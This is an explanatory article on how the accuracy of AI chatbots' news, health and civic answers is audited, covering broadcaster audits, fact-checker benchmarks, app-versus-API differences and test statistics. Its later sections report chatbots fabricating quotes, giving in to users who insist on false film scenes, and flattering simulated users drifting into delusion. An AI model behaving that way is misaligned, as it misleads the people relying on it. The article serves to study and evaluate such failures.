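When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT about climate change, it answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analyzed in 2024. Both numbers are in the source, but the scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. A test with an answer key might well have marked "25" as correct, but a reader would have concluded that climate change intensified only about one in nine of the events studied.

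Outdated information can also get past a simple check. Copilot's response to the BBC was that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A tester who checked only whether the article supported the claim would probably have passed it. In another case, Perplexity found nothing on the website of GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and answered that according to GPB he had not made one.

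Some evidence suggests that open questions produce worse errors than questions with a fixed answer. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) describes a *BMJ Open* study in which researchers put 250 health questions to five chatbots in February 2025. They rated about 50 replies "highly problematic", meaning roughly that a layperson who followed the advice could come to harm or choose a treatment that doesn't work. Forty of those replies answered open-ended questions. The broadcasters found that 48% of replies to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant fault other than sourcing, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A test made up only of short, settled facts would therefore make the assistants look better at news than they are.

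### How 22 broadcasters marked the news

The EBU and BBC audit involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. All of them used the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The questions came from their audiences' searches and were not chosen to provoke errors.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster typed the questions into the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, with default settings and a new chat each time. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran 2.5 Flash. The free versions of Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test.

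In total, 271 journalists marked 2,709 replies to the shared questions, without the assistants' names. They also marked 353 replies to local questions, which the main figures leave out. There were five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotes;
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources given support the claims;
- whether the reply separates opinion from fact;
- editorialization, meaning opinions that the assistant adds and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster;
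- context, meaning whether a non-expert would get enough information to understand the answer.

A journalist could report no issues, some issues or significant issues on each. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, judged by the facts on the day of the reply. Staff at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue. That check could remove false alarms, but it was much less likely to find errors the first journalist had missed.

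The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of replies. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Opinion and editorialization problems each affected 6%. In total, 81% of replies had at least one issue, significant or minor.

### Did Gemini come last?

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its replies, about twice the share of any other assistant. But the accuracy figures in this table, which come from the counts in the report's appendix, show that it was not by far the least accurate of the four.

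| Share of replies | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Significant context issue | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Significant inaccuracy, quotes aside | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Any inaccuracy, quotes aside | 45% | 51% | 46% | 50% |

Gemini had the fewest significant inaccuracies, with 94 in 675 replies, and ChatGPT had the most, with 135 in 678. The order changes if minor inaccuracies count, because Gemini had more of those than the others. It also changes if misquotations count. Among replies that contained direct quotes, 20% of Gemini's had a significant problem with the quotes, compared with 4% of Copilot's. With quotes included, all four assistants had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of replies, which is too close to rank them.

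The EBU did not publish the share of each assistant's replies that had a fault other than sourcing, and its counts for each type of fault give only a range. For Gemini, the share would be about 51% if no reply had more than one type of fault, and about 18% if the faults overlapped as much as possible. Gemini would still rank last at 51%, but it could rank first at 18%.

Gemini's low count of inaccuracies may partly reflect its shorter replies. Several broadcasters described Copilot and Gemini as more concise than ChatGPT and Perplexity, and counting flawed replies favors assistants that write less. Brevity was probably a disadvantage on context, where the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot did worst because it gave the shortest answers.

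The audit is good evidence that Gemini handled sources badly in mid-2025. It doesn't show that Gemini got more facts wrong than its rivals.

### The broadcasters' own sources and their own journalists

Every question began with an instruction to use the sources of the broadcaster asking it, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The organizers wanted to see how the assistants used the broadcasters' journalism, but few ordinary users would type such an instruction.

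The instruction may have affected Gemini more than the others. In 54% of its replies, Gemini credited information to a broadcaster with phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources" but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of replies. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been following the instruction only in its wording. If so, the 72% figure overstates the sourcing problems that ordinary users met. The instruction can't explain all of these problems, though, since 42% of Gemini's replies had no link to a specific page. A second run without the instruction would have shown how much it affected the results.

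Journalists have a clear advantage when marking replies about their own outlet because they know what they published. When Perplexity answered the BBC's question about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, it quoted a city council spokesperson. The BBC's journalists could not find the quote in the cited article or anywhere else. Perplexity had also reworded a real quote from a union leader and left it in quotation marks.

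The disadvantage is that broadcasters are not neutral about AI companies. In the same report, they ask regulators to act and demand more control over how assistants use news, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 participants, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. One of the five criteria, editorialization, mainly concerns damage to the broadcaster. For example, SVT was troubled that Gemini had listed it among the critics of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, which matters much more to SVT than to someone who wants to know about Orbán. After an earlier BBC audit, The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* suggested that independent reviewers and a comparison with human error rates would make such studies more useful. The EBU audit had neither, and although the EBU accepts in its report that all news organizations sometimes make errors of this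 type, it doesn't estimate how often.

Some newsrooms probably marked more strictly than others, which hiding the assistants' names could not prevent. The share of replies with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%. Some of this spread must come from differences between languages and in the news available online, and the EBU warns against comparing countries. But each broadcaster marked all four assistants on the same questions, so a strict newsroom was strict with all of them. The comparison between assistants is therefore more reliable than the headline figure of 45%, which could have been much higher or lower with different journalists.

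### From 51% to 37%

The BBC had run a similar audit on its own in December 2024, so its results can be compared over about six months. The share of replies with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 replies to 37% of 237. Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%. Most of that improvement came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%, and from Copilot. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. ChatGPT's result is not surprising, since it ran GPT-4o both times.

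Two differences between the rounds bias the comparison in opposite directions. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions, which would normally be weaker, in the second, so the results would understate the real improvement. However, coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so the second round had fewer breaking stories, which assistants are known to handle badly, and this would exaggerate the improvement. The published figures don't show which effect was bigger, but a fall of 14 points probably includes some real progress.

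The assistants also refused questions less often. They refused 13 of the BBC's questions in the first round and one in the second. Across all the broadcasters in 2025, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions.

When the EBU (2025) released the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It does not appear to have published another round since. Coverage of its campaign for AI regulation in July 2026, such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the October 2025 figures. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The figures describe four free products as they were in early summer 2025, so readers can't use them to choose an assistant now.

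### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started an audit that it intends to repeat. In August 2026 it published a collection of chatbot mistakes about wars, AI-generated images and royal quarrels, but this didn't show how many replies were right. Its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, followed in October 2026 and avoids this problem by putting the same questions to every model. It tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

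The charity asked its questions every day for ten weeks. They ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. For the first report, staff marked the repeated replies to 22 of the questions by hand against reference answers, which the charity published with the results. The five criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which covers balance and whether a reply spreads misinformation.

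Models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. They repeatedly made two kinds of error that a specialist in British public life would notice. They gave outdated figures or policies as current, and they stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. The second error could lead someone in Scotland or Northern Ireland to claim the wrong thing or miss a deadline. In a few cases a model's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

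Daily repetition is the main strength of this design. The broadcasters recorded each reply once, so they could not tell whether an assistant always got the Pope wrong or did so only occasionally. Ten weeks of replies can distinguish a persistent error from an occasional one, and can show how long an assistant takes to reflect a rule change. But repeating the same 22 questions doesn't broaden the test. A model that always fails one question loses about 4.5 percentage points, so a small gap between two models could come from a single topic. The benchmark is better suited to identifying which kinds of civic question assistants get wrong in Britain than to ranking the assistants.

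### Testing with false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, runs a narrower audit that tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard uses three kinds of prompts. An innocent prompt asks about the claim neutrally, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malign prompt imitates someone who wants to spread it.

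NewsGuard reasonably argues that all three types of prompt occur in real life, but they measure different things. A chatbot that repeats a hoax in answer to a neutral question has misinformed the user. If it writes a fake news story for a propagandist, it has failed to prevent misuse, but the user already knew the story was false. An average over all three types mixes hallucination with resistance to misuse, and a chatbot could do well on one and badly on the other.

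NewsGuard usually publishes only the average for all the chatbots it tests. It explains that every major chatbot has repeated false claims, and that naming the worst would distract from flaws the whole industry shares, much as blaming one social media company would. This is a reasonable argument for publishing the average but a weak one for withholding individual scores, because NewsGuard also says that some models perform better than others, and a person choosing between them would want to know which. NewsGuard did release scores by chatbot in August 2025, and says it may do so again as chatbots become widely used consumer products.

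The August 2025 audit also found that chatbots had stopped declining to answer. According to the EBU's report, the share of prompts without an answer fell from 31% to zero in a year, while the rate of false information nearly doubled. NewsGuard linked the two changes. Its test is well suited to detecting chatbots that repeat false claims, but it can't detect ones that reject true claims, because every claim in the test is false and a chatbot that called every claim a hoax would get a perfect score.

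A 2026 test by NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR had more encouraging results. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported for NPR that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the story in about three-quarters of 180 replies and failed to challenge it in 12, while search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results.

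Roughly 33 replies neither debunked the story nor failed outright. The six chatbots had twelve failures, an average of two each, so one more or one fewer could change their order, and how those 33 replies were scored would matter more than the failures. The result supports comparing chatbots with search engines on this kind of question, but not ranking the six chatbots. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent what people normally ask.

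### Two consumer tests with different winners

Smaller audits do publish rankings, but they disagree. The British consumer organization Which? has tested assistants twice. In September 2025, it asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and its specialists marked the 228 replies (Laughlin, *Can you trust AI?*). Perplexity came first, ChatGPT second to last and Meta AI last. One question wrongly gave the annual allowance for an Isa, a tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the mistake.

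In 2026 Which? asked five free tools 15 questions about personal finance. This time Gemini came first with 68%, followed by Copilot with 66% and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, with 63%. Perplexity dropped to joint last with ChatGPT, at 60%.

Perplexity may have become worse relative to its rivals, it may be weaker on money than on law and health, or the result may reflect the small number of questions. The 2026 test gave each reply up to 20 marks for accuracy, so Gemini's 67% is an average mark, not the share of its answers that were correct. ChatGPT and Perplexity got 58%. Over 15 questions, the nine-point gap is 27 marks out of 300, which two very bad answers could account for. Google complained that 15 questions were not a representative sample, which is a fair objection to the ranking. OpenAI said its own tests with web search switched on gave different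 results.

The specialists' individual findings are more reliable than the scores. ChatGPT made up a savings account and sent people with lost pensions to an advice service that had closed. Copilot and AI Overviews used capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Anyone in Britain can check these errors, which would be serious whichever assistant ranked first.

### Grok at the top and at the bottom

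*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) compared the free versions of eight chatbots in 15 countries during 2025. It covered 30 combinations of country and topic, such as the caste system in India and drug use in Romania. One group of specialists wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic. A second group then questioned the chatbots in English and local languages and scored the replies from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. This meant that nobody scored a chatbot against their own text, a precaution the broadcasters did not take with their own journalism. But the scorers had typed the questions themselves, so they presumably knew which chatbot they were scoring.

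Grok had the highest average (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10), Perplexity (4.03), DeepSeek (3.78) and Meta AI (3.63).

The study in *BMJ Open* gives a very different impression of Grok. It found no significant difference in overall quality among its five chatbots, but Grok produced more highly problematic replies than chance would explain, and Gemini produced the fewest. The BMJ puts Grok's total at 29 out of 50. That exact number is doubtful because it would be more than half of the study's highly problematic replies, which is hard to reconcile with the finding on overall quality.

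Both results could be right. The medical researchers wrote questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, and they admit that this may have exaggerated the problem. Dragomir and colleagues asked short, neutral questions. Grok may have been better at describing institutions than at resisting a loaded question about cancer treatment. The two teams may also have tested different versions of Grok, since one ran its tests in a single month and the other over several months of the same year.

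The scores also measure different things. Only a quarter of the civic score is for factuality, so a chatbot with 3 for factuality and 5 for everything else would average 4.5 and beat one with 5 for factuality and 4 for everything else, which would average 4.25. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) report different scores for the quality of the chatbots' medical information, but they stress that the differences do not establish greater factual accuracy.

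Broad measures can also make assistants look much less truthful than they are. In May 2026 the company Forum AI reported on more than 3,100 questions it had put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Both figures are reason for voters to worry, but only the second measures how often answers contained false statements.

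Specialists can score accuracy separately from other qualities, and do so consistently if the criteria are clear. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* had five reviewers independently score 300 replies about diabetic nerve pain for safety, accuracy, agreement with medical guidelines and practical usefulness. The reviewers agreed closely on all four. When an audit publishes separate scores like these, readers who care mainly about false statements can look at accuracy alone.

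## Whether a test matches what people use and ask

An audit can grade every reply accurately and still test a version of the assistant that few people use, or ask questions that few people ask. OpenAI and Google both raised objections of this kind when Full Fact contacted them about the chatbot mistakes it published in August 2026.

### Full Fact's dispute with OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, Full Fact began questioning AI models each time it was about to publish a fact check. The reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask, such as whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities. Full Fact sent the question through the API to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), then asked it again once the fact check was online.

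Over five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all mistook an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one. Many entries cover more than one model, so the 39 entries contain 67 wrong replies: 26 from Grok, 12 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions, so nobody can calculate error rates from these counts.

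OpenAI replied that Full Fact had used the API and so had not tested the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves, a difference it considered important to the results. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that the developer channel "isn't representative of how most people use AI". It also said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". X did not respond about Grok.

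Full Fact defends sampling several versions by saying that outsiders can't tell which one people are using in an app. That is reasonable, given that OpenAI's own help pages contradicted each other about which model free users had. The age of the models also can't explain all of Gemini's errors, because Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to Google's newest generation. But the companies still have a point, because ChatGPT was running GPT-5.5 Instant for at least part of the trial, and Full Fact's results do not cover it.

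OpenAI's complaint about links could affect the 32 of the 39 entries that concern pictures or videos. A model that can't open a link can't examine the linked picture, and might have done better if given the file itself. But people also paste links into chatbots, and a model that calls a picture real without having seen it has still stated a falsehood as fact.

Google's retest is weaker evidence than it seems because Google changed the version, the channel and the date at once, so its result can't show which of them mattered. The date could matter because Full Fact asked its first questions before publishing its fact checks, while Google ran its retest after they were online, where Gemini could find them. In Full Fact's second round, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window answered correctly.

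A better retest would change one thing at a time:

- To measure the effect of the channel, ask the current app and the matching API model the same question within minutes of each other, before any fact check appears.
- To measure the effect of the version, put the question to the old and new models through the API at the same time.
- To measure the effect of the fact check, repeat both comparisons after publication.

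The tester would also need to repeat each question in fresh chats, try it with the picture attached, and publish both the right and wrong replies. If, before publication, the Gemini app debunked claims that the API models accepted, Google would have shown that Full Fact's findings don't apply to most of its users.

### The same questions through the app and the API

Wang and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons on standard test questions instead of news. Their software held each question until the app and API sessions were all ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds. All seven systems scored lower in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points. This supports the companies' claim that API results don't carry over to their apps, but the difference did not favor the apps. However, the researchers kept web search off where they could, and search is the most likely reason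 an app would do better on breaking news.

One of their tests used 200 questions from AA-Omniscience, the set of hard factual questions from Artificial Analysis. These are the shares that each system answered correctly:

| | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Thinking setting | 63.2% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Fast setting | 63.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 49.9% |
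| GPT-5.3 Instant | 50.4% | 48.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.1% | 11.6% |

Gemini's Fast setting beat GPT-5.4 Thinking by five points through the API but lost to it by two in the apps. The rest of the order stayed the same, since most of the gaps were wide. The researchers warn against comparing companies on these figures because their accounts were on different kinds of plan. On MMLU, a general knowledge test where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the API ranking barely predicted the app ranking. So a large lead in an API test probably holds in the app, but a lead of two or three points may not.

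The cause of the accuracy gap between the apps and the API models is unclear. The researchers gave the API models system prompts that had circulated online as the apps' own. This made the API replies about as inconsistent as the apps' replies but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy. The app and the API may run different models under matching names, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

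The difference between API and app results can change direction from one model to another, so a tester can't correct for it by taking a few points off every API score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. They scored ChatGPT for behavior such as flattery and treating a delusion as true. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behavior through the API as in the app. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the app showed more of it than the API.

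Sources and moderation also differ between the API and the web interface. A German study of more than 24,000 answers about news, described by The Decoder, found that ChatGPT drew more on encyclopedias and niche websites through the API than on the web. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences between the two channels in how ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements, which could change how often they abstain.

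The software vendor Genezio reported a more dramatic result in *Zero query overlaps between GPT-5.2 (API) and ChatGPT.com*. In 3,645 conversations about British banking, the API and the website never ran the same web search. But ChatGPT's searches vary a lot even when someone repeats a question in the same app, so the finding means little without knowing how often the app repeats its own searches.

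### Search, reasoning and the price of the plan

Settings within one product can matter as much as the channel. Citing OpenAI's documentation, stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gave GPT-5.2 Thinking a hallucination rate of 10.9% and added that the rate fell with web browsing on. Aigazine reported from the same documentation that 5.8% of the model's responses had at least one major error. Browsing probably explains most of the gap between the two figures. Two readers who each saw only one figure could easily differ by about a factor of two in how reliable they thought the model was.

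Search seems to help models more than extra reasoning does, at least with fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models judged whether claims were true. Without help, they scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning added only 0.06 on average and sometimes lowered the score. Search helped more, but unevenly.

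OpenAI's announcements usually show its models at their best settings. Each score on its launch page *GPT-6 Astra* is the highest the model reached at any level of effort. The scores come from the API or a research setup, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's results may differ slightly because of system prompts and tools. OpenAI therefore advertises its models with the kind of test it objected to when Full Fact ran one. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to OpenAI's scores and Full Fact's test.

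Whether the user has a free or paid plan also matters. The EBU and BBC tested free versions, and Product.ai found twice as many costly errors in free Claude as in paid Claude. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) compared free and paid models in 1,320 simulated health conversations, but looked mainly at qualities other than accuracy, such as readability.

### Memory and location

The blog post *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether a developer can make a model reason more through the API. ChatGPT told one no and the other yes. The post suggests the wording, the custom instructions or the earlier conversations as possible reasons. The difference could also have been chance, which the colleagues could have tested by repeating the question several times in each account.

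Most testers use new accounts with memory off, which makes a test easier to repeat, but many users have months of history in their accounts. Tests can also miss the effect of a user's location. Prescriptions are free in Wales, for example, but most working-age adults in England pay for them. An assistant given the user's location can correctly tell someone in Cardiff that prescriptions are free, while a model tested through an API without a location has to assume one or explain both rules. A tester could ask the question from several accounts set up with different locations and mark each reply by the rules that apply there.

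### Updates under an unchanged name

Even a tester who uses the right app on the right plan may be measuring a version that is no longer in use. The best-known early evidence came from Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared ChatGPT's behavior in March and June 2023. According to Fortune (2023), they asked it whether 17,077 is prime and told it to show its reasoning. It did so in March but had stopped by June, "for reasons that are not clear", as Zou put it.

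Kirgis and colleagues had a similar experience with newer models. They tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and its behavior had completely reversed. The scores a company reports for its older models can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, says that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch.

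Academic publishing is slow compared with the release of new models. BMJ Future Health (2026) reported the *BMJ Open* study of health questions in May 2026, fifteen months after the researchers put the questions to the chatbots. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who can't publish quickly can at least record the date of every reply and repeat some of the questions just before publication to see whether the results have changed.

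### Traps, searches and real conversations

Full Fact's questions all concerned claims suspicious enough for a fact-checker to investigate. NewsGuard starts from claims it knows to be false, as it did with NPR in the propaganda test that Huo described. Trap questions like these are an efficient way to find harmful errors, since a random sample of a thousand ordinary questions might include none about faked war footage.

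The drawback is that a change can make an assistant worse on traps but better on other questions. This may have happened in the year before NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, when chatbots began repeating more false claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), web access and fewer refusals had also made them more useful and accurate on some prompts. A test of ordinary questions might well have shown an improvement.

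Questions drawn from search data, like those the public broadcasters used, are closer to everyday use. They show what people want to know without requiring any company to release private conversations. But people often type a few words into a search engine and a whole paragraph into a chatbot, and they may use the two for different subjects. Popular searches also tend to be about topics that many websites cover, which models answer most accurately.

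A random sample of real conversations avoids these problems because it contains easy and hard questions in the proportions people ask them. Only the companies have such samples in full. According to Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations and found incorrect claims in about 0.8% of cases.

### OpenAI's tests on its users' conversations

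For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI instead took ChatGPT conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, removed identifying details and ran Astra on them. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often the model repeated the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in everyday use and warns readers not to treat them as real-world hallucination rates.

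Selecting conversations this way can also favor the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 10% of all questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. Users flag 100 of the old model's mistakes. When both models then answer those 100 questions, the old model gets 70 wrong again and the new model gets about 10 wrong. The new model appears to make one-seventh as many errors, although the two are equally accurate overall. The test leaves out questions that only the new model gets wrong, because nobody has used that model yet. In practice models share many errors, which would shrink this effect, and OpenAI does not specify in its card which earlier models produced the flagged conversations. The test also leaves out errors that users did not notice and so could not flag.

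The "hallucination rate" of 4.2% that reporters quoted for Astra came from a different test, which probably doesn't concern facts about the world. OpenAI's launch page lists it among the results on alignment, which means how well a model keeps to what people intend. OpenAI also reports there that Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The published hallucination rates, 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, have almost exactly that ratio. If these are the same result, the rate measures things like claiming to have a tool that the model lacks. The page's table has columns for Claude and Gemini, but they are empty for this test, so it can't be used to compare companies.

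Outsiders can't check any of this. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticized the card for its lack of detail, also told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions, which helps its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on testing at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are normal, but that companies should explain what changed.

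OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the conversations, which may contain people's medical or financial details. But without them, nobody else can check whether OpenAI made an honest mistake in its testing. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a publicly available health test, because it had set the test up wrongly. Other researchers could catch a mistake like that by running HealthBench themselves and comparing scores.

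### When the user insists

Most tests ask a question once and mark the reply. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and Georgia Tech wanted to know what happens when the user is mistaken and keeps going. Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, call their method HAUNT, short for Hallucination Audit Under Nudge Trial. It has three steps:

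1. The model writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 popular films.
2. Each model judges whether the statements are true, including those that other models wrote, and may answer that it doesn't know.
3. A simulated user tells the model that its own two false statements describe the user's favorite scenes.

In a separate experiment, the user chatted about a film, then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and repeated the question once if necessary. Only about 12% of the films mention Hitler.

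| Model | Accuracy when judging statements | Accepted its own false scenes | Confirmed a Hitler reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 95% | very few | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 13% | 68% |
| Grok 4 | 92% | 11% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 59% | 56% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91% | 65% | 77% |

Without pressure, only about four points separated the best model from the worst, but the gap was much wider under pressure. DeepSeek invented a prison escape attempt for *The Shawshank Redemption* and then praised it as "gut-wrenching". The type of pressure also mattered. GPT-5 resisted its own false scenes far better than Gemini did, but confirmed Hitler references more often. A tester who ran only one of these experiments could have ranked either model ahead, depending on which one they chose.

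A model that denied every Hitler reference would score zero, so Claude's low figure doesn't by itself show that it can recognize real ones. Claude confirmed a reference in 92 films, but only about 34 of those had one, and it missed about 80 films that did. GPT-5 found almost 90% of the real references but confirmed more than 570 that don't exist. Claude was still much more accurate overall, but it was worse at recognizing real references than its low figure might suggest.

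The results also depend on the subject. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 162 of the most cited scientific papers, the models resisted pressure well. The method has no answer key, so some of the "false" scenes may be real, and a model that accepted one of those was right.

HAUNT tested models through the API, and RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* acknowledges that the web versions may behave differently. Wang and colleagues found signs that models give in to users more easily in apps than through the API. In one of their tests, a model read someone's account of a quarrel, then a version with the roles reversed. It should not have sided with the narrator both times, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 27% of cases through the API and 56% in the app. Five of the other six systems also did so more often in the app; GPT-5.3 Instant was the exception.

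### How the mix of questions picks the winner

Even with identical versions and no pressure, the choice of questions can decide which assistant wins. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the quality of models' answers about British government services varied significantly, particularly on specialized questions. Suppose assistant A is better on common questions and B on rare ones:

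| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Common questions answered correctly | 95% | 90% |
| Rare questions answered correctly | 50% | 70% |
| Overall, if 10% of questions are rare | 90.5% | 88% |
| Overall, if 20% are rare | 86% | 86% |
| Overall, if 50% are rare | 72.5% | 80% |

Suppose assistant A answers 95% of common questions and 50% of rare ones correctly, while assistant B answers 90% and 70%. Their overall accuracy is equal when 20% of the test questions are rare. A tester who copies everyday use might include 10% rare questions and find that A wins, 90.5% to 88%. Another who wants a hard test might include 50% and find that B wins, 80% to 72.5%. Even if both testers mark every answer correctly, their rankings differ because they chose different shares of rare questions.

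No single mix of common and rare questions suits everyone. A tax adviser, for example, asks far more rare questions about tax than most people do. If the tester publishes a separate score for each kind, the adviser can work out that B is the better choice for anyone who asks rare questions more than a fifth of the time.

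## How many questions, how many repeats, and how reliable the marking is

Even a tester who uses the right version and a sensible mix of questions can ask only a small sample of what people might ask. Another sample, another run or another grader would give different scores. Before naming a winner, the tester has to work out how large a gap between systems luck or bad marking could have produced.

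### Thirty shared questions

Suppose assistants A and B answer the same 30 questions. A gets 24 right and B gets 19, so A leads by 80% to 63%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 15 | 9 |
| A wrong | 4 | 2 |

Only the 13 questions that exactly one assistant got right help show which is more accurate. A got nine of them right and B got four. If the two were equally accurate, each of these questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of A getting at least nine would be 1,093/8,192, or 13%. The exact paired test also counts results at least this lopsided in B's favor, which doubles the figure and gives a p-value of about 0.27.

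By convention, researchers accept a gap as more than luck when p is below 0.05. With 13 disputed questions, that takes a split of at least 11 to 2. A p-value of 0.27 means that two equally good assistants would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time. It doesn't mean that A and B are equally good, or that there is a 27% chance that they are.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer Bayesian methods for small tests, partly because these give the probability that one model is better than another. A Bayesian analysis starts with an assumption about what is likely and updates it with the results. If every possible split of the disputed questions is equally likely at the start, a result of 9 to 4 gives a 91% chance that A is better. Someone who has to choose an assistant could reasonably choose A on those odds, but they are a weak basis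 for a published ranking because the starting assumption treats huge gaps as being as likely as small ones. Treating huge gaps as less likely would bring the figure closer to 50%.

### How many questions a five-point gap needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a gap that really exists. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. When both assistants answer each question once, it is approximately

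n = 7.85 × d ÷ g².

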